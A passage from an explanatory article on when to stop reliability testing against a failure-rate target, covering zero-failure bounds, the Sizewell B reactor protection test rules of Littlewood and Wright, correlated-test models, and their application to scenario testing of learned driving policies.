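# When to stop testing against a failure-rate target: from safety-critical software to learned driving policies

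## What a stopping rule promises and what it assumes

Testers use a stopping rule to decide, from the results so far, whether to accept a system for release, reject it, or keep testing. In safety engineering, the rule goes with a failure-rate target, which is the highest acceptable failure probability per use, or failure rate per hour or mile. Targets vary widely. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) cites one failure in 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and one failure in a billion hours for aircraft flight control.

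Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 uses and a system has passed every test. A thousand passes are too few to justify claiming that it meets the target, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would still pass 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the system fails a single test, so that it passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n.

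Now let p be the target itself, 0.001. A system exactly at this limit passes n tests with probability 0.999^n, and any worse system passes them with a smaller probability. The testers choose how large a risk of being fooled they will accept, call it α, and look for the n at which the borderline system's chance has fallen to α:

(1 − p)^n = α, and therefore n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

With α = 0.05, which engineers report as 95% confidence, the answer is 2,995 tests. With α = 0.01, reported as 99% confidence, it is 4,603. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives this second number for a reactor protection system. Solving the same equation for p gives the zero-failure bound, the upper limit on the failure probability after n tests without a failure.

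| Target (failures per use) | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the 95% bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only disaster rates above 3% at 95% confidence.

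Some systems run continuously and have no separate uses to count. If such a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). The required test time without a failure is therefore t = −ln α / λ, where α is the accepted error and λ is the target rate. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes about 46,000 hours without a failure, which is more than five years on one machine. The same formula applied to the aircraft target gives 4.6 billion hours, or about half a million years.

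The bound limits only the risk of accepting a bad system, and good systems often fail the test. A system twice as reliable as the target, with p = 0.0005, passes all 4,603 tests only 10% of the time, and one ten times as reliable passes 63% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must be about ninety times as reliable as the target.

### Two meanings of confidence

In the frequentist reading, which the derivation above uses, "99% confidence" means that if the system's failure probability were above the target, test results this good would occur less than 1% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 99% probability of meeting its target, because the calculation ignores how likely the system was to be bad before testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) explain this in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency,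 using the example of two components with the same target. One is small and carefully inspected, and the other is large and comes from a company notorious for poor work. The frequentist formula requires the same number of tests for both, although most people would want stronger evidence about the second.

A Bayesian analysis does produce a probability that the system meets its target, but it also requires a prior distribution, which describes the assessor's uncertainty about p before testing. The assessor then updates this distribution with the test results. Littlewood and Wright use the uniform prior, under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n passes, the probability that p is below 0.001 is 1 − 0.999^(n+1), which reaches 99% at n = 4,602, one test fewer than the frequentist count.

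The near-agreement depends on the uniform prior. That prior gives even odds that the system fails on more than half of its uses, which is an odd belief about a professionally engineered system, and other priors that represent ignorance equally well give different answers. With a beta distribution whose parameters are both one half, another common choice, the expected failure probability after a long run of passes is about half what the uniform prior gives. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior that reflects what the assessor knows. Littlewood and Strigini also prefer Bayesian methods, but they concede that customer and supplier may have to negotiate the prior, and that if the two cannot agree, they may have no practical option but to use the more pessimistic one.

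Either way, the claim is weaker than it sounds. Littlewood reports a simple Bayesian argument that a system that has run for some number of hours without a failure has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without one.

### Five assumptions

The expression (1 − p)^n assumes that the testers draw their tests from the situations of real use in the right proportions, that the outcomes are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, that the testers recognise every failure, and that they fixed the rule before they saw any results. Statisticians call part of this "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that no test influences another and that all have the same chance of failure.

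The distribution of situations in real use is called the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini define it as the set of probabilities of all the input cases that the software can meet in a given spectrum of uses, where an input case may be a whole sequence of sensor readings. The profile is also the main source of randomness in when failures occur. Littlewood points out that a faulty program fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault. The program itself need not behave randomly, but nobody can predict when such an input will next arrive. A failure probability therefore describes a system in a particular environment, and the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. If testers leave out a class of situations, the resulting error is at most the probability of that class in use. With a target of 0.001, leaving out situations that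 make up 1% of use could produce an error ten times the target.

Tests can fail to be independent for ordinary reasons. Littlewood and Strigini mention internal variables that carry over from one test to the next, computers that stay overloaded for a while, and control software whose inputs follow a slowly changing physical process, so that if the program mishandles one reading, it will probably mishandle the next. This positive correlation makes the estimated failure probability too optimistic. In an extreme case, where every test is a near copy of nine others, 4,603 passes provide about as much evidence as 460 independent ones, and the 99% bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The handbook recommends making each test run long enough, a whole space mission or mission phase if necessary, that successive runs are independent in real operation as well, though the same budget then covers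 fewer runs.

Using a single p also assumes that the system stays the same. When a safety-critical system fails a test, its developers repair it, which makes it a different program. Littlewood stresses that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the record from before the repair contains no information about that harm. The approach Littlewood calls conservative counts only the failure-free running since the last change, so each change resets the count to zero.

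Testers call the person or program that decides whether a test passes an oracle. If the oracle detects only a fraction O of failures, the chance that a test reveals a failure is O × p, and the number of tests needed grows by a factor of about 1/O. An oracle that catches 90% of failures raises the number from 4,603 to 5,115, and one that catches half raises it to about 9,200. The correction is easy if O is known, but O is usually a guess, and it may be lowest for the subtle failures that matter most.

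The last assumption is that the testers don't change the rule after seeing results. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system put through the 4,603-test trial repeatedly, without repairs, will eventually pass, whatever its true failure probability. A borderline system has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. This is an example of optional stopping, which means using the results to decide whether to extend or end a test whose error rate was computed for a fixed length. Testers can still watch the results as they arrive, and a rule can end the test at the first failure. But changing the rule afterwards invalidates the error rate, and for the same reason Littlewood and Strigini recommend that the two parties agree on the confidence level beforehand.

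### Driving policies, scenarios and simulators

The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so the bound applies to neural networks as well as hand-written code. A learned driving policy is trained on data to map observations to actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current range of inputs (camera images, laser and radar measurements, maps and route commands) and outputs (steering and throttle, or a planned path for the next few seconds). Most developers train such policies to imitate expert drivers; fewer use reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for good outcomes. Once an imitation-trained policy departs from what the expert would have done, it can reach states that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors that compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Successive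 moments of one drive are therefore far from independent, and a tester who counted each video frame as a test would overstate the evidence. A sensible unit is at least a whole encounter with other traffic.

Engineers call such encounters scenarios, which are descriptions of a course of traffic events. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer offer scenarios as an alternative to validation by distance driven, which they consider too expensive for highly automated vehicles. They distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario is in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario gives ranges for the quantities involved, such as the speeds and the gap between the vehicles. A concrete scenario gives each quantity an exact value, and only a concrete scenario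 can be run. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) adds the oracle by defining a test case as a scenario together with pass and fail criteria. Probability distributions over the ranges are optional in a logical scenario. Without them, the ranges show which speeds and gaps can occur but not how often, so a tester who samples evenly from the ranges has no reason to think that the tests follow the operational profile.

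Most scenario tests run in simulators, because dangerous encounters are rare on the road and expensive to stage. This use of simulation predates automated driving. Aircraft makers have long used test rigs known as "iron birds", and a simulator supplied the demands for the reactor test. Littlewood and Strigini caution against "open loop" simulation, which replays recorded inputs regardless of what the system does, because in reality the system's outputs affect what it meets next. The same issue has become central for driving policies. Guan and colleagues report that comparing a policy's planned path with a recorded human one is easy to run and reproduce, but often fails to measure whether the policy avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions affect what happens next, which is much closer to the kind of test the bound assumes. Even then,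 p is the failure probability in the simulated world, and the test does not show how close that is to the failure probability on the road.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Testers choose different tests depending on whether they want to find and remove faults or learn how reliable the system is. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first debug testing and the second operational testing. Debug testers look for failures at extreme values and under heavy load, while operational testers sample inputs from the operational profile and observe any failures that occur.

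Finding many faults may not make a system much better, because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. In data from large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program might have one fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and fifty that each cause one once in ten million uses. A debug tester who removes all fifty lowers the failure probability by 0.000005, while an operational tester who finds and removes the more frequent one lowers it by 0.001. In the models of Frankl and colleagues, each approach improves software more than the other in some cases, depending on where the faults lie and how good the debug tester's hunches are.

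When the goal is to measure a failure rate, passing a set of deliberately hard tests is stronger evidence than passing the same number of ordinary ones, provided the tests really are harder. But Littlewood and Strigini note that turning this evidence into a bound on the failure rate requires knowing how much the selection raised the chance of a failure, and usually nobody knows that. If the hunch behind the selection is wrong, the biased tests can be worse evidence than unbiased ones.

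Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply the distinction to automated driving. Accumulating miles resembles operational testing because the road supplies situations in their natural proportions, while scenario-based testing is closer to debugging because it concentrates on risky encounters. They include when to stop among the questions that current scenario-based practice cannot answer. Developers often stop after covering a certain share of the possible scenarios, but coverage does not give a crash probability, so the remaining risk is unknown even when coverage is complete by some criterion. In their view, scenario tests can still support an estimate if the testers explicitly account for how probable each logical scenario is and how its concrete cases are distributed.

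## The reactor protection test: 4,603 demands without a failure

Littlewood and Wright developed their stopping rules after one of them took part in a negotiation between an electricity company and a nuclear regulator. The company wanted software to run a reactor's primary protection system, which must shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state when the plant's sensors show a dangerous condition. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The chance that the system fails on a randomly drawn demand is its probability of failure on demand, or pfd, and the design required a pfd of at most 0.001.

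The regulator based its licensing decision on qualitative arguments. Separately, the company volunteered a statistical demonstration in which the system would have to handle 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. That number was rounded up from 4,603, which is enough for 99% confidence, and 5,000 gives 99.3%.

A target of one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable for the reactor because the plant had several other lines of defence, above all a simple secondary protection system that used no software.

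Littlewood and Wright do not name the reactor, but it was very probably Sizewell B, which had the same kind of system and the same target. Its software was controversial. Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a British Computer Society group on safety-critical software, told The Independent that it was unsatisfactory to rely on 100,000 lines of code. Roy White, Sizewell's control and instrumentation manager, answered that the reactor's safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. The pfd target specifies how much imperfection was acceptable. *Sizewell B*, an entry in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, lists what the regulator wanted before it would let the software operate: excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to finished product.

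### Why independence was plausible

Demands on a protection system come far apart in time, so the circumstances of one have usually disappeared before the next arrives. Each demand also ends in a shutdown, and Littlewood and Wright think it reasonable to assume that the system retains no memory of earlier events after it restarts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this "reset" as a typical justification for assuming independence, but they also work out how doubting independence weakens an assessor's conclusions.

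The parties also agreed to two other assumptions behind the zero-failure bound. They accepted that the company's simulator could produce demands in the proportions of real operation, and that someone could correctly judge whether the system had done its job on each demand. If either assumption was wrong, no number of passes would reveal it.

The engineers built the operational profile in two stages. They first listed types of demand, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and gave each type a probability. They then described the demands within each type by parameters, such as the size and position of the break, and gave the parameters a probability distribution. To generate a test, they drew a type and then its parameters. Driving engineers use the same two levels when they choose parameter values to turn a logical scenario into a concrete one, but logical scenarios often lack the probabilities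 that the reactor engineers had at both levels.

### Whether the test took place

Littlewood and Wright do not say whether the company ran the 5,000 demands or how the system did. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test programme that fits the offer. It was to use a representative set of the protection equipment and a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates, and the company had scheduled it for the second half of 1992. Tooley and Stokes presented the paper in September of that year, too early to give a final result. The best-known example of a zero-failure test therefore has no reported result, and its value lies in the reasoning about what should happen if the system failed.

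*Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports the result of a later British test, on replacement software for the Dungeness B nuclear power station. The more critical parts of the software passed 395 statistical tests without a failure, which gave at least 98% confidence in a pfd below 0.01. That claim is much easier to support than the one for the reactor protection system. Against a target of 0.001, 395 passes would give only 33% confidence.

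The method has since become part of British regulatory guidance. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes a 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the final protection-system software for Hinkley Point C, a new station, for 99% confidence. Passing all 50,000 would support a pfd slightly below 1 in 10,000 by the zero-failure formula. Functional testing of the system was still under way when the British nuclear regulator inspected it in March 2024 (ONR, 2024).

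### What to require after a failure

If the system failed on demand 1,000, continuing the test could still meet the statistical target, because one failure in 6,636 demands also gives 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001. But the regulator could not license a safety-critical system with a known fault, so the company would have to find the fault, remove it and test again. It was not settled how long the new test should be.

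The regulator proposed treating the repaired software as new and repeating the same test, with no credit for demands handled before the failure. Engineers still do this. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes tests by the energy company EDF on a device that should raise an alarm when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In more than 3,000 randomised tests of about a minute each, the device missed some changes that were just over the 60-unit threshold. The engineers traced this to an undocumented feature that rounded the seven-second window to the nearest five seconds. They reconfigured the device, ran a fresh set of tests and saw no failures.

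Littlewood and Wright object that starting again from zero discards the failure as well as the good results, so it is less strict than it sounds. An early failure may point to poor production practices or a design that is too complex, and repairing one fault fixes neither. They argue that some of the evidence from the failure should carry over even if the company scrapped the system and built another, because the same team would probably build it and the failure would also suggest that the problem is hard.

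Under their alternative, the parties can state at any moment how many more demands, n, the system must handle without a failure to pass. n depends on the whole record so far. Each failure ends the current test, and the testers compute a new n after the repair. A poor system may never pass this way, but it would eventually pass by luck if the testers kept repeating the same test.

To compute n, Littlewood and Wright start from the uniform prior. If the true pfd is p, the probability of a particular record with r failures in n demands is p^r (1 − p)^(n − r). Because the prior is flat, the updated distribution of p has the same shape, which is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1. Each success multiplies the curve by 1 − p, which shifts the distribution towards zero, and each failure multiplies it by p, which shifts the distribution towards higher values.

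The testers then look for the smallest total number of demands N at which the probability that p is below 0.001 reaches 99%. With one failure in the record, the probability that p lies above the target is

0.999^(N+1) + (N + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999^N.

At N = 6,635 the two terms are 0.13% and 0.87%, which add up to the permitted 1%. The totals for zero, one, two and three failures are 4,602, 6,635, 8,402 and 10,041. Littlewood and Wright prove that the frequentist totals are always one higher. We will call this the pfd rule, because its target is a limit on the pfd.

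Only the number of failures and the total number of demands matter, so testers can list the required totals before they begin and subtract the demands already run. After a failure on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle 5,635 more demands without a failure, about a thousand more than the original test. The requirement is 6,634 more if the failure comes on the first demand, and 2,033 more if it comes on the last one, demand 4,602. If the first failure comes on demand 1,200, 5,435 demands remain (the paper mistakenly prints 5,335, which doesn't match its own table). If the system fails again 2,500 demands later, it has used 3,700 and must then handle another 4,702 without a failure.

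The next test is longer than the original if the failure comes before demand 2,033, and shorter if it comes after. Less reliable systems are more likely to face the longer test, as they should be. If a system exactly at the target fails the original test, there is an 88% chance that it does so within the first 2,033 demands. For a system ten times as reliable, the chance is about 50%.

The reactor engineers found it convenient to generate all the demands in advance and run them in batches, one type of demand at a time. When the first failure appears then depends on which batch comes first, so the testers can't stop at that failure. They have to finish all 4,602 demands with a program they already know to be faulty before they look up the total number of demands required. One failure adds another 2,033 demands, and a further failure among those adds another 1,767. Batches can also make the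 rule stricter, because a fault that stays in the program throughout may cause several failures, each of which raises the total, even though one repair would prevent them all.

### A target for survival

Littlewood and Wright are not satisfied with the pfd rule. A claim that a system has a pfd below 0.001 with 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is between 0.001 and 1, and doesn't specify how bad it might be in that case. People tend to overlook this and treat 0.001 as the worst case. The claim also doesn't give the probability that the system will get through its working life without a failure, which is what a plant operator most wants to know.

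They therefore propose a second kind of target, the chance of surviving a stated number of future demands, which gives what may be called the survival rule. If p were known, the chance of surviving the next m demands would be (1 − p)^m. Since p is uncertain, they average this over the updated distribution. After n demands without a failure, the average is

(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m).

With n = 4,602, the chance of no failure is 99.0% over the next 46 demands, 90.2% over the next 500, and 82.2% over the next 1,000. A protection system that faces one demand a year would face about 46 in its working lifetime.

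One failure in the record adds a second factor, n / (n + m), and each further failure adds another of the same kind. These factors show a weakness in the pfd rule, which lets testers make the same claim, 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, about systems with different chances of surviving the next 1,000 demands. The chance is 82% for a system that passes without a failure and 76% for one that passes after a single failure.

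The survival rule keeps the predicted survival constant and lets the test length vary. The totals below come from Littlewood and Wright, who chose a survival target of 99.0% over 46 demands so that a system with no failures would face the same 4,602 demands under either rule.

| Failures in the record | Total demands under the pfd rule | Chance of then surviving 1,000 more | Total demands under the survival rule |
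|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 82% | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 76% | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 71% | 13,855 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 60% | 46,239 |

Littlewood and Wright call the survival rule conservative because the test required after a failure is always longer than the original. Even if the system first fails on demand 4,602, it must then handle 4,627 more without a failure. After a failure on demand 1,000, it must handle 8,229 more, compared with 5,635 under the pfd rule. They prove that this property holds for any target of survival over more than one demand, and the increase in test length grows with the number of demands the target covers. If the target is survival over 1,000 demands, a failure on demand 4,602 means the system must handle another 5,079 without a failure.

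Part of the difference between the rules comes from the way Littlewood and Wright matched them. The two targets require the same number of demands if nothing fails, but they accept different systems in the long run. Under the pfd rule, the number of extra demands required for each further failure falls from 2,033 towards 1,000, so a system that fails once in 2,000 demands will eventually pass if testing continues long enough. Under the survival rule, each failure adds about 4,626 demands, because a system with a known pfd would need to fail less than once in about 4,626 demands to survive 46 of them with the required probability. A regulator who adopts the survival rule is therefore also choosing a target more than four times as strict.

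Under the survival rule, restarting from zero is always too lenient, because it requires no more testing than the original test did. The shortfall is smallest when the failure comes at the end, or when the testers finish the whole set before making a repair. If the alarm device Kuball describes had failed just once in a completed set, a new set of the same length would fall only slightly short of what the survival rule requires. But each additional failure would require roughly another full set, and Kuball does not give the number of failures. Since the failures had one known cause, an engineer could fairly object that counting each one separately is too harsh.

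### The even chance after a run without failures

For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Wright replace the count of demands with the time on test, t. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and they treat all rates as equally likely beforehand. After j failures in time t, the chance of surviving a further time s is

(t / (t + s))^(j + 1).

With no failures and s equal to t, this is one half, the 50:50 result that Littlewood reports. After one failure in time t the chance is a quarter, and after two, an eighth. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of s to t enters the formula. To be 99% sure that a system will survive some period, testers need a run without failures that is 99 times as long, so a ten-year mission would take 990 years of failure-free testing.

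The even chance depends on the prior. An assessor whose earlier evidence is worth as much as another failure-free run of length t would put the chance of surviving a further t at two thirds. Good evidence from before the test can therefore extend a claim by a modest factor, but not far beyond the experience that supports it.

### What an extension does to the error rate

The frequentist totals of 4,603 and 6,636 demands each have an error rate of 1%, but only if the testers choose the total in advance. If they plan 4,603 demands and extend to 6,636 after a failure, a bad system has two ways to pass, and the error rate rises above 1%.

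Take a system exactly at the target, and suppose that the repair leaves its pfd unchanged. It handles the first 4,603 demands without a failure with probability

0.999^4603 = 1.0%.

It can also fail once among those demands and then handle all the rest up to demand 6,636. The failure can fall in any of 4,603 places, and the other 6,635 demands must succeed, so the probability is

4,603 × 0.001 × 0.999^6635 = 0.6%.

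The true error is therefore about 1.6%. If the testers would also extend a second time, to 8,403 demands, it rises to about 2.0%. With no limit on the number of extensions, a system exactly at the target is certain to pass, because its failure count will eventually fall far enough below the average by chance.

Restarting the test from zero after a failure is worse. The error rises to 2.0% with one retry of the full 4,603 demands and to 3.0% with two. Under the survival rule, the error stays at about 1.05% however many extensions the testers allow, because a failure lengthens the required test so much that a system at the target rarely goes on to pass. This is a reason to prefer the rule even for testers who don't use Bayesian priors.

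None of this changes the Bayesian figure of 99%, because the updated distribution depends on the demands and failures in the record, whether or not the testers planned to extend the test. But testers who extend after a failure and then report "99% confidence" in the frequentist sense claim an error rate that their procedure does not have.

They can avoid this by planning the extension before the test starts. One way is to split the permitted 1% equally between two ways of passing. The system passes if it handles 5,296 demands without a failure, or if it fails once in those 5,296 and then reaches a total of 6,963 without another failure. The first stage is 693 demands (15%) longer than the ordinary test, but a system ten times as reliable as the target passes 85% of the time instead of 63%. Statisticians have developed this idea into sequential tests, which control the error over many possible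 stopping points.

### Repairs that make the system worse

All these calculations use a single value of p throughout, although the developers change the program after every failure. Littlewood and Wright defend this simplification only for successful repairs, which lower the pfd. Their rules ignore this improvement, which they think is right for a safety-critical system because faults differ by orders of magnitude in how often they cause failures, and nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the pfd.

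They concede the other half, that a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm. The regulator wanted to start again from zero because of this risk. A repair that merely fails to work worries Littlewood and Wright less, since the developers would normally catch it by rerunning the old tests. They say that a model of the repair process would lead to still more conservative rules, but that building one does not seem easy, and they do not attempt it. The lack of such a model also matters for driving policies, where a repair often means retraining.

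The gap weakens the pfd rule more than the survival rule. Suppose a good system fails on demand 4,602, and the repair leaves it with a failure probability exactly at the target. Under the pfd rule it needs only 2,033 more demands without a failure, and its chance of passing is 13%, far above the 1% that the regulator thought it was accepting. The survival rule requires 4,627 more, which cuts that chance to slightly less than 1%. Because every new test under the survival rule is longer than the original, the repaired program must qualify on its own record, as the regulator wanted, and the earlier failure still counts against it.

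## The reactor test again, with doubts about independence

The figure of 4,603 demands for the reactor protection system depends on the demands being independent. Littlewood and Wright found this plausible because the system shuts down and restarts after each demand. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who also finds it plausible but isn't certain, and work out how much that doubt should lower the assessor's confidence. They find that even a small doubt can limit the confidence that testing justifies, however many tests the system passes.

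### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao use a two-parameter model that Klotz published in 1973. The parameter x is the pfd, and λ is the chance that a failure is followed immediately by another failure. If λ equals x, a failure doesn't affect the next demand, so the tests are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster (positive correlation). If λ is smaller than x, a failure makes another one on the next demand less likely than usual (negative correlation).

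The model keeps the overall failure probability at x throughout the test, so runs of failures must begin as often as they end. This fixes the chance that a pass is followed by a failure at (1 − λ)x / (1 − x). For a clean record, the system must pass the first demand and then avoid this switch n − 1 times, which happens with probability

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

With λ = x, this becomes the familiar (1 − x)^n.

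Suppose x is 0.001 and λ is 0.9. A run of failures then lasts ten demands on average. Since the system still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, runs begin only about once in 10,000 demands. A system exactly at the target therefore has a 63% chance of passing all 4,603 demands, compared with 1% if failures were independent. The testers need about 46,000 demands to bring that chance down to 1%.

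For rare failures, the required number of tests grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 at λ = 0.5 and 100 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, a system that passes the first demand passes all the others, so the formula reduces to 1 − x for any n, and passes after the first add no evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Nobody knows λ, so in an ordinary Bayesian analysis the assessor would have to say how probable every combination of x and λ is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those probabilities and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

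A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), includes a simple case. The assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is at most 0.00001, which was the developers' goal, and wants to know how confident to be that it is below 0.0001. The assessor has no view on how the other 25% is distributed. If the tests are independent, the worst prior puts the 75% at exactly 0.00001 and the 25% just above 0.0001. Good software is then as prone to failure as the assessor's statement allows, and bad software is as hard to detect as possible. After n passes, the confidence that the software meets the target is

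0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n),

which reaches 99% at about 38,850 passes. The frequentist count for the same target is 46,050.

No assessor believes that the pfd has only two possible values. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain that the stated probabilities represent the assessor's beliefs, while the worst-case prior is a cautious reading of them. They also point out that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst prior for a limit on the pfd can differ from the worst prior for surviving the next 1,000 demands, so the two kinds of target that Littlewood and Wright proposed need separate calculations.

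### Confidence that rises and then falls

In their main example, Salako and Zhao use a target of 0.0001, which applied to the secondary protection system at Sizewell B. Their assessor gives a full prior for the pfd but only three probabilities for λ: 5% that the tests are positively correlated, 5% that they are negatively correlated, and 90% that they are independent.

As the system passes more tests, the assessor's confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would if the assessor were certain that the tests were independent. Then the rise slows, and confidence peaks and falls towards zero. This happens with all three priors that Salako and Zhao try. One of these priors gives 63% confidence in the target before any testing. By their formula, confidence under this prior peaks at about 83% after about 22,000 passes and falls to 65% after 100,000. By then, an assessor with the same prior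 and no doubts about independence would be more than 99.99% confident.

The simpler assessor from the companion paper shows how a clean record can lower confidence. Give this assessor the same 5% doubts. The worst-case prior now takes 5 of the 25 percentage points that belonged to bad software and assigns them to bad software with λ = 1. That leaves three explanations for a clean record:

- The software is good, with a pfd of 0.00001 (75% before testing). It passes n tests with probability of about 0.99999^n.
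- The software is bad, with a pfd of 0.0001, and the tests are independent (20%). It passes with probability 0.9999^n.
- The software is equally bad, but its tests are perfectly correlated (5%). It passes with probability 0.9999, however long the test.

Early passes are mainly evidence against the possibility that the software is bad and the tests are independent, so confidence rises. But even good software fails occasionally, and if the tests are independent, it has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 of them and less than one chance in 20,000 of passing a million. Only perfect correlation makes such a long clean record likely. The table gives the resulting confidence that the software meets the target. In the last column, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software has no faults at all.

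| Tests passed | Certain independence | 5% doubt each way | 5% doubt each way, software possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% (peak) | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 67% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 94% |

Perfect correlation represents more ordinary problems, even if it seems far-fetched for a reactor that restarts after every demand. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be easier than real demands, or that the oracle may miss failures. Either problem could let bad software pass any number of tests, so the assessor needs other evidence about the simulator and the oracle. One check is to run a program with a known fault and see whether the test catches it.

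Doubts about negative correlation hardly matter. In the most extreme case, λ = 0, a pass always follows a failure. When failures are rare, almost every demand follows a pass, so the chance of failing after a pass rises only from x to x/(1 − x). For a pfd of 0.0001, this lowers the chance of passing 100,000 tests by about one part in a thousand. Negative correlation could arise if testers mixed very stressful demands with easy ones, making failures and passes tend to alternate. If no failures appear, the stressful demands were probably not so hard for this software.

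### How much of the result is pessimism

The fall to zero depends on the worst-case prior's pessimistic assumption that all the positive correlation occurs with bad software. An oracle that misses failures could just as well accompany good software. If the assessor in the table thought correlation equally likely in both cases, confidence would peak at 97% after about 52,000 passes and then drift back towards the original 75%, so testing alone still wouldn't bring this assessor to 99%. Salako and Zhao would answer that the assessor has no evidence to exclude the worse arrangement. That answer has some merit, since a careless developer might produce both poor software and a poor oracle.

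A belief that the software may have no faults softens the result considerably, because fault-free software passes any number of tests. With belief θ in fault-free software, doubt φ about positive correlation and target b, confidence rises towards

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

and stays there. In the companion paper's reactor example, the assessor is 70% sure that a simple protection system has no faults. With a 5% doubt, confidence would level off at 93%, and to reach 99% the assessor would need to bring the doubt below about 0.7%. This way out is not open to developers of driving software, which Salako and Zhao say nobody can expect to be fault-free because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

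The companion paper shows how much a small doubt about independence can weaken the claim for software that has faults. After 100,000 passes, an assessor who is certain of independence can claim a pfd below 0.000047 with 99% confidence. If the assessor instead sees a 0.35% chance of positive correlation, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times weaker.

Oddly, a few failures can help build confidence. Under perfect correlation the record would be all passes or all failures, so a single failure among many passes rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao apply the method to road mileage and find that confidence can then approach certainty, given enough further passes. The reactor's assessors could not make much use of this, because a reactor failure leads to a repair, while the Klotz model assumes that x and λ stay fixed. The model also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous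 ones.

### Many variants of a few situations

Correlation is a much larger problem for driving tests, because testers often build it into their scenario libraries. Suppose a developer records 100 traffic situations and makes 100 variants of each by slightly changing speeds and distances, and the policy passes all 10,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the developer could claim a failure probability below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. If the variants of each situation pass or fail together, the runs count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 0.03.

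Running the variants in random order does not help. The Klotz model relates each test only to the one before it, so it would no longer capture the clusters, but the library would still contain only 100 situations.

The bound of 0.03 holds however strongly the variants are correlated, provided that the situations are independent draws from the operational profile and the variants keep the profile's proportions. If the policy fails a randomly chosen run with probability p, its chance of passing all 100 variants of a situation is at most 1 − p. Its chance of passing the whole library is therefore at most (1 − p)^100, which is the chance of passing 100 independent tests.

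A developer who wants to claim more has to show that the variants are only partly correlated. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With m runs in each cluster, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

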